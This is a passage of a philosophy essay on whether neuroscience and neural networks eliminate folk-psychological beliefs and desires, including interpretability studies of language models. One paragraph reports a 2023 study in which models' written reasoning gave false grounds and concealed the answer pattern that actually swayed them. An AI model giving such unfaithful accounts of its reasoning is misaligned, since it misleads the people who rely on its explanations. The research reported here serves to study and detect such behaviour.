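Paul Churchland's own comparison with physics also helps defenders of folk psychology. When we say that an object has a mass of five kilograms, we use a number to describe it, but we do not expect to find a numeral inside it. We could likewise use a sentence to describe what a rat believes without implying that anything in the rat resembles a sentence. Horgan and Woodward similarly treat "believes that the train is late" as one complex description of a person, and deny that it relates her to a separate object such as a proposition.

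This reply has a drawback, because a map cannot easily represent everything that a sentence can. It can show where the station is, but it cannot easily show that no trains run on Sundays, or that the train will be late if it snows. Churchland's laws about fear and action depend on this kind of logical structure. If maps guide much of what people do, these laws describe people only roughly.

Place cells are also awkward for eliminativists. They suggest that a rat's brain represents where things are, and that the rat relies on this representation when it sets off for food and will go to the wrong place if someone has moved the food. We would expect much the same of an animal with a false belief. Patricia Churchland herself told Mölder that they wanted a notion of representation that is "sort of like belief but is not tied to language". If neuroscientists have found such representations, they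 have corrected a philosophical theory of belief, but they have not shown that nobody believes anything.

### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists know more about how desire works. Most people expect to enjoy what they want, and researchers long assumed that the chemical messenger dopamine produced the enjoyment. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that wanting and enjoying can occur separately.

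They judged a rat's enjoyment by its face. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped eating and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge instead raised dopamine by injecting amphetamine into rats' brains. When a cue for sugar appeared, these rats worked harder to get it, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted it. *Does Addiction Have A Subject?* describes the general finding that interfering with these dopamine circuits does not reliably change pleasure.

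In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the theory of addiction they built on the distinction between wanting and liking. They argue that drugs can make the dopamine system lastingly oversensitive in some people, who then want the drug more without liking it more.

Some neuroscientists put "wanting" in quotation marks because they do not mean quite what other people mean by the word. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that this state need not involve a conscious goal. Ordinary wanting does have a goal, which a person could state by saying "I desire that …", according to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*. For example, a woman who has given up smoking may feel a strong pull when she sees a lighter, even though she would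 say she wants never to smoke again.

Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, tries to work out which of these states is desire, using a method called natural kindism. The method is to start with what desire is supposed to do, which is to produce intentional action, and look for whatever does this in the brain. If a single kind of state does it, desire is that kind of state, and if none does, scientists should drop the concept.

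A simpler theory equates desire with a disposition to act. In a well-known objection, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. The man has the disposition, but he does not seem to want the radios on.

Pober looks instead to the brain's reward system, as Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had done before him. This system produces prediction errors, like those in theories of delusion, by comparing the reward an animal expected with the reward it receives. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that could earn apple juice by pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice is worth 1, the errors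 look like this:

| | Light blinks | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trials | 0 | +1 |
| After learning | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, but no juice comes | +1 | −1 |

Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward when it arrives. Pober instead identifies desire with the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding. In one of his examples, a man remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it much too sweet. Pober thinks the man obviously wanted the bar. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory he did not, though he may have wanted the taste he remembered.

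Pober's stronger argument is that a desire has to move someone to act before she has what she wants, when the reward system can only be making a prediction. Arpaly and Schroeder object that a prediction can be true or false, while a desire cannot. Pober replies that a person can both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The belief and the desire have the same content but differ in what she should do with it. If the day turns out grey, she should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should use it to satisfy the desire.

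The choice between the theories bears on how much blame addicts deserve. Addictive drugs make the reward system overestimate how rewarding they will be. Arpaly and Schroeder think that this error adds to an addict's motivation without being part of her desire, and that she therefore deserves less blame. If Pober is right, the error is part of her desire, and their argument fails.

A 2013 experiment challenges the idea that desires are learned expectations. Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever signaled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats a strong need for salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state. In Pober's account, information about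 the state of the body enters the calculation of the reward received. To explain the rats' behavior, he would have to let that information change the expected reward as well. He also acknowledges that Berridge and others dispute whether the dopamine system calculates reward at all.

These discoveries partly vindicate the concept of desire. Churchland saw no prospect of connecting the categories of folk psychology with neuroscience, but researchers can increase or decrease something very like wanting by changing dopamine. The discoveries also give reason to distinguish kinds of desire that the everyday concept groups together, since a cue can attract someone who expects no pleasure and has no corresponding goal. People already knew that they could crave things they no longer enjoyed, but folk psychology did not explain how. The concept of desire has not been replaced, because researchers still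 explain why an addict reaches for a drug by saying that she "wants" it.

But Pober's theory covers only what people want for its own sake. Most desires in everyday explanations, such as the wish to catch a train, depend on beliefs as well as these basic desires, and nobody has tied belief to a brain system in the same way.

### Do mental capacities match brain regions?

Research on the brain has also raised doubts about many mental categories besides belief and desire. A cognitive ontology is the list of mental capacities and states that a science of the mind assumes to exist. In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that the usual list fits the brain badly. Brain scans don't show the ideal one-to-one match between capacities and brain structures, which would let researchers predict either from the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people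 use the same regions when they name pictures, tell braille patterns apart and decide whether words rhyme. Tasks that seem to call on a single capacity can also activate quite different regions.

Price and Friston's main example was a region near the back of the brain, the left posterior lateral fusiform. In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst lists the functions researchers had assigned to it, including processing written words, the appearance of animals, and information from sight and touch. Price and Friston proposed a single function to cover them all, "sensorimotor integration". Critics replied that this label is too broad to explain anything.

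In 2010, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues used data from many brain-imaging experiments to revise part of the list. They took five terms from research on how people control their own thoughts and actions: cognitive control, working memory, response selection, response inhibition and task switching. They then tested whether the patterns of brain activity associated with each term differed. Response selection had a distinct pattern, but they could not separate working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control from one another, and the results for task switching were unclear. They suggested that the five supposed capacities might be only two or three, though they admitted that their data were noisy.

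This result is a problem for psychologists more than for ordinary people, who rarely talk about response inhibition. Self-control is closer to a folk concept, and the evidence suggests splitting it instead of merging several categories. Patricia Churchland told Mölder that putting off a reward and stopping an action already under way depend on overlapping but slightly different circuits. Some rats are good at one and bad at the other.

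Many critics also reject the demand for a one-to-one match. Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez remarked in 1993 that the brain has no "tennis forehand area". A forehand combines many simpler operations, but it is real, and a coach can explain why a player's forehand fails. Believing something may be at least as complicated.

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, give a deeper reason why brain data alone cannot settle the list. Suppose researchers study response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a face unless a signal tells them not to. In the Simon task, people may have to press a left-hand button when something appears on the right, and so must suppress the urge to respond on the right. It is not obvious whether the two tasks measure the same capacity, because the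 Simon task may also test how people choose between responses.

A natural way to find out is to check whether both tasks use the same mechanism in the brain. But no two brain events are exactly alike, so the researchers have to decide which differences matter. They also have to decide which of the many active cells belong to the mechanism and which merely keep it running. Both decisions require some idea of what response inhibition is, which is what the researchers were trying to find out.

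Francken and colleagues call this the cycle of kinds, and they do not think it is hopeless. The first people to measure temperature faced a similar circle, since they needed reliable thermometers to study heat and some knowledge of heat to tell which thermometers were reliable. They gradually improved both. If psychology works the same way, neuroscientists cannot simply discover the correct categories by studying the brain and discard everyday ones they don't find there. Defenders of folk psychology also cannot treat its categories as fixed, because each round of revision may change them.

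A recent dispute over whether language and memory are separate capacities, discussed by Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) in *Language and/or memory*, illustrates the problem. In an automated analysis of brain-imaging studies, the map of regions active in language correlated at 0.37 with the map for memory. Three people with severe amnesia, none of whom had a typical language disorder, named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did. Language and memory might therefore share a mechanism, or one might depend on the other. Piai and colleagues conclude that more data will not be enough unless researchers also clarify what kind of relationship they are looking for.

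Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, suggest using evolution to decide such questions. A bat's wing, a whale's flipper and a human arm look different and do different things, but biologists count them as versions of the same forelimb. Similarly, Krickel and Goddu would count two mental capacities as the same if both depend on the same mechanism to develop and evolution has preserved that mechanism. Their example is human grammar and birdsong. Children and young songbirds both have to hear others before they can talk or sing properly, and both practise first, which children do by babbling. Some of the brain cells involved are also similar. Krickel and Goddu do not yet know whether this is enough to make grammar and birdsong one capacity.

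To apply their test to belief, scientists would check whether a rat's knowledge of its way home and a person's knowledge of a timetable develop through the same mechanism. This would give them a principled way to decide whether the rat has beliefs. The test would also conflict with functionalism, because Martians share no ancestors with us and so could not have beliefs in this sense, however similar their behaviour.

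### What to do with categories that fit badly

Pain is a useful test of what should happen to an everyday category that does not match how the brain is organised, because nobody doubts that pain matters. In 1965 Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall challenged the idea that special receptors send pain signals to a pain centre in the brain. Researchers now think that pain has sensory, emotional and cognitive aspects, which involve different pathways. Gligorov describes evidence that other sensations activate much the same sensory and emotional pathways to a similar extent, even in people who lack the receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.

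Valerie Hardcastle concluded in 2001 that people should revise the category of pain everywhere, including in ordinary speech. She would replace it with two concepts, one for a system that monitors damage to the body and one for a system that inhibits the first. This would bring everyday talk closer to the science, but it is hard to see how it would help someone with a minor injury such as a stubbed toe.

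Other philosophers would drop such categories from science only. Edouard Machery named this position scientific eliminativism, and Jennifer Corns applies it to pain. She thinks the many kinds of pain share no mechanism, so scientists will explain more if they stop treating pain as one thing. Everyone else can keep the word, just as people find it useful to talk about Sunday mornings although no scientist studies them.

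Gligorov argues that this halfway position is unstable. Her reasoning, in outline, is:

1. Scientists have a reason to drop "pain" only if they use it for the same thing as everyone else. If they had given the word a meaning of their own, they could simply improve their definition.
2. The everyday concept also explains and predicts. People expect a hot stove to hurt and a painkiller to help. If its failure to pick out a real kind makes it a bad concept for scientists, it is a bad concept for everyone.
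3. Patients and doctors need a shared concept of pain for treatment to work.
4. So if scientists should drop "pain", ordinary people should too.

She doesn't want anyone to drop it. In her view, doctors already bring their patients' idea of pain closer to the scientific one, for example when they explain that a sore knee is arthritic. Folk psychology can therefore improve without being eliminated, and she explicitly rejects Churchland's claim that it has stood still.

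The third step is the weakest. A mechanic can learn a lot from a driver's complaint of a funny noise without supposing that funny noises have anything mechanical in common, and a doctor can use a patient's report of pain in the same way. Gligorov also bases her claim that patients' concepts change mainly on what doctors tell patients and on evidence that expectations affect pain. In one study she cites, the drug remifentanil gave patients twice as much relief when they expected it to work as it otherwise did. This shows that something very like a belief can alter a drug's effect, but not that the patients' concept of pain had changed.

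Scientific eliminativism would be harder to carry out for belief than for pain. Neuroscientists who study single cells could easily do without the word "belief". But psychiatrists have no better concept for describing delusions, and social psychologists have none for explaining why strengthening an intention changes what people do.

Dewhurst sees no need to revise or abandon folk psychology. He thinks eliminativists and many of their opponents wrongly assume that people who talk about beliefs are trying to describe mechanisms in the brain. In his view, people talk about beliefs to understand one another, and they are describing what a whole person tends to do, say and feel. For example, someone who believes that the train leaves at six tends to set out in time to catch it and is surprised to find the platform empty. Dewhurst takes from Dennett the idea that such patterns are real but can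 be seen only at a certain level of description. If he is right, it does not matter to folk psychology that beliefs match no brain region.

This fits everyday practice better than either form of elimination, and it still leaves folk psychology testable, since people can be wrong about the patterns. But people also cite beliefs as causes, and Horgan and Woodward rejected Dennett's view for this reason. They thought a useful fiction could help predict an action but could not explain it. Dewhurst's dispositions are more than fictions, but even Jackson and Pettit's man with a radio receiver in his skull could have them, so what goes on inside a person still matters.

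Whether beliefs match anything in the brain matters in ordinary cases too. Suppose a woman believes her train leaves at six and also that her neighbour is coming round early to borrow a ladder. Either belief would dispose her to get up at five. Her husband says she got up because of the train and not the neighbour. For him to be right about which belief made her do it, something in her brain has to make that true.

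## Whether neural networks store separate beliefs

If the husband is right that his wife got up because of the train, her belief about the train must be able to cause her to get up while her belief about the neighbour plays no part. Artificial neural networks gave the Churchlands a reason to doubt that beliefs are separate in this way, and gave Paul Churchland a working alternative to thinking in sentences, which he had lacked in 1981. The attempt to explain thought by networks of this kind is called connectionism. Laakso and Cottrell (2012), in *Churchland on Connectionism*, write that a 1986 paper cemented his position as "Ambassador of Connectionism to Philosophy".

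### Knowledge without sentences

A neural network consists of simple units with connections of different strengths between them. Each unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds into it by the strength of the connection, adds up the results, and adds a fixed number of its own, called its bias. Write aᵢ for the incoming activities, wᵢ for the strengths and b for the bias. The unit's own activity is then

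a = s(Σ wᵢaᵢ + b)

where s squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train a network, researchers give it examples, compare its answers with the right ones, and have a program adjust the strengths and biases slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times.

One of Paul Churchland's examples was a network that learned to tell the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks without being given a definition of a mine. Its knowledge lay in its connection strengths, and its response to a particular echo was a pattern of activity, which one can write as a list of numbers, or vector. Clark's *Dealing in Futures* quotes a 1989 passage in which Churchland described thinking in general as "a kinematics not of sentences but of high-dimensional activation vectors".

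Networks also offered a way to explain how infants learn before they have any propositional attitudes, which Churchland thought folk psychology could not explain even in principle. Clark points out that a network can develop ways of representing things that nobody built into it, while on Fodor's theory a learner can only recombine concepts it was born with. If Lakatos was right that only a better theory can refute a theory, eliminativists needed an alternative like this, however crude. McCauley (1993) notes in *Brainwork* that Churchland relaxed his eliminativism at several points while working out the alternative, though he remained unsympathetic to folk psychology.

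### A network that learned sixteen propositions

Stephen Stich, who had argued against belief in 1983, worked with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon on what such networks would mean for folk psychology. Their 1990 paper, *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, starts from an assumption they find in everyday explanation and call propositional modularity. On this assumption, beliefs are separate, meaningful states that people can gain or lose one at a time, and one belief can help cause an action or a conclusion while others play no part.

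They illustrate it with a man, Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He may have forgotten nothing else. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about which one Clouseau used.

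Older models of memory fitted this assumption well. In one kind, each proposition had its own node in a diagram, which a programmer could delete without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues built a network that did a similar job without any such nodes. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit, with 68 connections and five biases. They trained it to tell ten true propositions from six false ones, each coded as a string of 16 digits. The table shows some of them.

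| Proposition | Code for the animal | Code for the feature | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | True |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | False |
| Fish have eggs (added later) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

Training stopped when the network's output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "cats have legs" (true) and "cats have scales" (false).

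Everything it had learned was in those 73 numbers, and each number helped with many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network in the same way but added a seventeenth proposition, that fish have eggs. The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity.
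2. In networks like these, no separate part or state represents any one proposition, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition played a role in a particular answer.
3. So these networks contain nothing that we could plausibly identify with beliefs.
4. So if networks like these give the best account of human belief and memory, there are no beliefs.

The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues did not try to show that human memory works this way. They remarked that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist could use the same argument against connectionism. They also restricted the argument to networks whose knowledge is widely distributed, whose hidden units have no straightforward meaning, and which researchers offer as accounts of thinking itself. A network that only shows how brain cells carry out a process that can also be correctly described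 in terms of beliefs is not evidence against beliefs.

The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that start with different random connection strengths usually end up with different strengths throughout, even if they learn exactly the same things. A better way to find out what one new fact changes would be to teach the already trained network that fish have eggs.

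Ramsey and colleagues rejected several ways of identifying separate beliefs in the network. One was to treat a belief as a pattern of activity in the hidden units, which took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 when the network judged that dogs have fur. They objected that this pattern lasts only while the network is dealing with the question, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Another was to treat the belief as the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But all its dispositions depend on the same connections, so they saw no way for one to be active while another was idle.

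Ramsey and colleagues had less to say against the suggestion that the network stores each proposition separately in some way that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence alone. They conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if anyone found a hidden code of this sort in networks like theirs, but in 1990 they could reasonably leave it to their critics to find one.

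### Which belief did the work?

Andy Clark replied that we can tell which belief caused an action without finding a separate part of the network for it. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich explains that, on this proposal, we only have to ask whether the person would have acted as she did without the belief. Suppose a woman sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have called without believing there had been a crash, so that belief was a cause. Her belief that cats have fur was not a cause, because she would have called without it.

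Stich answers with an example in which Clouseau reaches his conclusion from his belief about the train and never thinks of the hotel. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

This is a good objection to the test, but the same difficulty arises with other kinds of causes. Suppose two boys throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, but the second would have broken it anyway. We still think the first stone broke the window, because we can follow both stones and see which one arrived first. Clark needed a way to follow the influence of a belief through a network, and nobody had one at the time.

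Clark also defends folk psychology in a way that doesn't depend on finding such a path. In *Dealing in Futures*, he accepts the Churchlands' view that the brain does not work with sentences, and he expects its parts to divide up their tasks in ways common sense would never suggest. This is supported by the odd and specific losses that brain damage can cause. But like Dewhurst, he thinks that talk of beliefs describes the whole person, so it doesn't matter if no part of the brain matches a belief.

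That is a plausible account of knowing about mines or trains. It does not help much with Clouseau, because he is inclined to rely on either belief but relied on only one this time.

### Scattered storage and separate beliefs

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a gap in the argument's second step. A network's representation of a proposition could have effects even if it is spread over many connections, with no distinct part of the network representing that proposition. She compares this to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. A biochemist may have no reason to treat the complicated structure that makes up the gene as a single thing, but geneticists are still right that the gene causes the disease.

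A toy example with invented numbers shows how scattered knowledge can also change one piece at a time. A single unit with two incoming connections, and no bias or squeezing, estimates an animal's weight in kilograms. The input for a dog is (1, 1) and the input for a cat is (1, −1). If the connections have strengths of 12 and 8, the estimate is 12 + 8 = 20 for the dog and 12 − 8 = 4 for the cat. To raise the cat's estimate to 6 and keep the dog's at 20, the strengths must become 13 and 7. Both connections have changed, and neither stores the cat's weight, but only the cat's estimate is different.

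Real networks have overlapping input patterns and more complex units. But Egan cites a small network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which one can add or remove a single representation that is spread across the network. So Ramsey and colleagues were right that no single connection holds a belief, but this does not settle whether beliefs are separate.

Egan's broader reply is that folk psychology has no commitments about how the mind is built. By the age of six or seven, children explain what people do by what they believe and want, but there is no evidence that they have any opinion about how beliefs work inside the head. Adults agree closely about who believes what, although most have no idea what beliefs are made of. Like Jackson and Pettit, Egan concludes that folk psychology describes beliefs only as inner states with certain causes and effects. Folk psychology would be false if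 most people were like Jackson and Pettit's man with the radio receiver, but nothing that connectionists hope to discover would threaten it.

Egan's evidence about children shows what people think about the brain, but their explanations require more than that. A six-year-old who says that her mother got up because of the train and not because of the neighbour has no theory of memory, but her remark is true only if her mother's beliefs about the two can have separate effects. Egan accepts this. She disagrees with Ramsey and colleagues about whether the separation has to be visible in the network's units and connections or could appear only at a higher level of description.

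In 2000, Nick Chater argued in *Contrary Views* that we might need to describe neural networks at a higher level, as handling structured propositions. He pointed out that transistors do all the work of a digital computer, but nobody could understand a database by studying only transistors. He added that there was not yet "even the ghost of a theory of meaning" for patterns of activity in a network. Researchers still have no complete theory of this kind, but they have since found ways to test what a pattern represents.

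### Looking for one proposition in a language model

Most of these tests use language models, which learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. According to the Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), the newer designs are a large technical advance but make little philosophical difference, because a language model still consists of layers of units and connection strengths. Language models have also removed one objection to the 1990 argument. Critics, including Dennett, doubted that anyone could train such a network on a few thousand propositions, and language models now answer questions about far more.

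Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews the main methods. One is to train a small program, called a probe, to tell from a network's activity whether a certain proposition is true. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board. Their probes got the state of a square wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for probes of an untrained network.

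A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore altered the network's activity so that it represented a black square as white, and the network then predicted moves that fit the altered board. This showed that the network had a state that represented a single fact and affected its predictions.

Those probes had to be fairly complicated. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that much simpler probes worked when used to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black. The information had been there in a simple form, but not in the terms researchers had tried. This is the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out. It also gives the Churchlands some support, because the network did not divide up the board as researchers had expected.

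Researchers use another method, causal tracing, to look for where a network stores a fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring certain activity in a middle layer did the most to bring "Paris" back, apart from restoring the last steps before the output. When they adjusted that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to travel to Rome.

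A person who learned that the tower had moved would draw the same conclusion, but she could also answer a question about famous towers in Rome, which the altered model could not do. Chalmers concludes that the method did not find a robust representation of the proposition. The researchers changed something narrower than a belief, closer to a habit of following one phrase with another.

In 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested more thoroughly whether a language model can acquire a single new belief. They checked whether the model used an invented fact in problems several steps removed from it, kept to it when challenged, and represented it the same way as facts it had learned normally. Editing the model's connections directly did badly on these tests. Further training on many documents that treated the fact as true often worked, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the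 world. The model then gave it up easily, and probes could tell it apart from what the model had learned before.

This resembles what common sense would expect of belief, since people also resist a claim that conflicts with everything else they know. But Henry can learn where his keys are from one remark, while changing the model's lasting knowledge took many documents. A language model can use a remark immediately within the same conversation, but the remark changes only its current activity, not its connections.

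The closest thing to Clouseau's case comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They described the activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in terms of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable topic, and traced how the features affected one another. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

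They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model therefore had two routes to the same answer, as Clouseau did, and the researchers could examine what each contributed. Stich's objection to Clark is much weaker when we can trace the routes like this. However, the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among its successes.

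Together these experiments weaken the second step of the 1990 argument. A network can learn by adjusting scattered connections and still have states that represent particular facts and have effects of their own. The conditional conclusion could still be true, because Ramsey and colleagues limited it to networks whose hidden units cannot be interpreted, but it would apply to fewer networks than they probably expected.

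None of this shows that brains contain such states. Like Centaur, these language models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up a human way of dividing the world into facts. The Othello network is a partial exception because it learned only from lists of moves, but Othello's rules and squares make separate facts unusually easy to define. Finding nothing like a belief in any of these networks would not have shown that brains lack beliefs either, because brains develop and learn differently.

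### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants researchers to go beyond single facts. He proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a network's propositional attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might record that its goal is to win, that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it now aims to make that move. A fuller version would also record which attitudes led to which others, which would directly answer the question about Clouseau.

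Chalmers describes listing a system's propositional attitudes as a project for several decades, and most of the obstacles concern what it takes to have a propositional attitude. Probes and causal tracing can only test propositions that a researcher has already thought of. A complete list is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or Paris is in Spain, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important.

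Sparse auto-encoders avoid the need to choose in advance what to look for. These are networks that learn to rewrite another network's activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. In a well-known example from 2024, about 100 out of 34 million units were active at a time, and one responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened the corresponding activity, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. But this method mostly finds concepts, and a proposition is more than a set of concepts. For example, the same concepts are active in "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this problem by finding how a model links a name to a country, which let them read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the model's activity.

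Just under half of the 34 million units seemed to have a meaning people could recognise. An eliminativist could fairly cite the rest as counterevidence. Researchers notice what they have words for, so their successes may make everyday concepts seem to describe a network better than they do.

A complete list of the propositions a network represents would not show its attitude to each one. A network might represent that a war has started because it takes this to be true, because it has this as a goal, or because it is working out what would follow. Existing methods deal mainly with states like belief and reveal little about goals. To train a probe, researchers also need to know which propositions are true, which is easy in Othello and much harder elsewhere.

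Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which would be a simpler source of evidence about their beliefs, but Chalmers warns that these accounts are often inaccurate. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the pattern. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right also misreported their reasons, so a false account of one's reasons does not prove that one has no beliefs.

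Chalmers says that most theories explain what a state represents by appeal to information, meaning what the state normally occurs with, or to use, meaning what it leads the system to do. Probes rely on information, and causal tracing relies on use. The Othello experiment is more convincing than most because it used both kinds of evidence.

Chalmers agrees with the Churchlands that belief and desire are crude terms, and he expects researchers to refine or replace them. His "generalized propositional attitudes" would include the map in a mouse's brain and even a thermostat's setting. But he thinks something like a model of the world and something like a goal will remain, because a description of every unit would let us predict what a network does but wouldn't explain why. This revision is far from what Paul Churchland predicted in 1981, but close to the milder view Patricia Churchland later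 described.

Other philosophers think belief requires much less than these experiments look for. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, which apply to a system largely regardless of how it works inside. It suggests that language models may have such states to a limited degree. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's readiness to attribute beliefs to these models is a reason to accept the attributions until there is a reason to doubt them.

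If belief requires so little, Egan was right that no discovery about connections could threaten it. But such discoveries would also do little to support folk psychology, since a concept that fits almost any mechanism tells us little about the mechanism we have. The husband's claim about the train is more specific, so it could more easily be wrong. To test it as researchers test a language model, neuroscientists would have to rerun his wife's morning with only her belief about the train changed, which they cannot do with a person.
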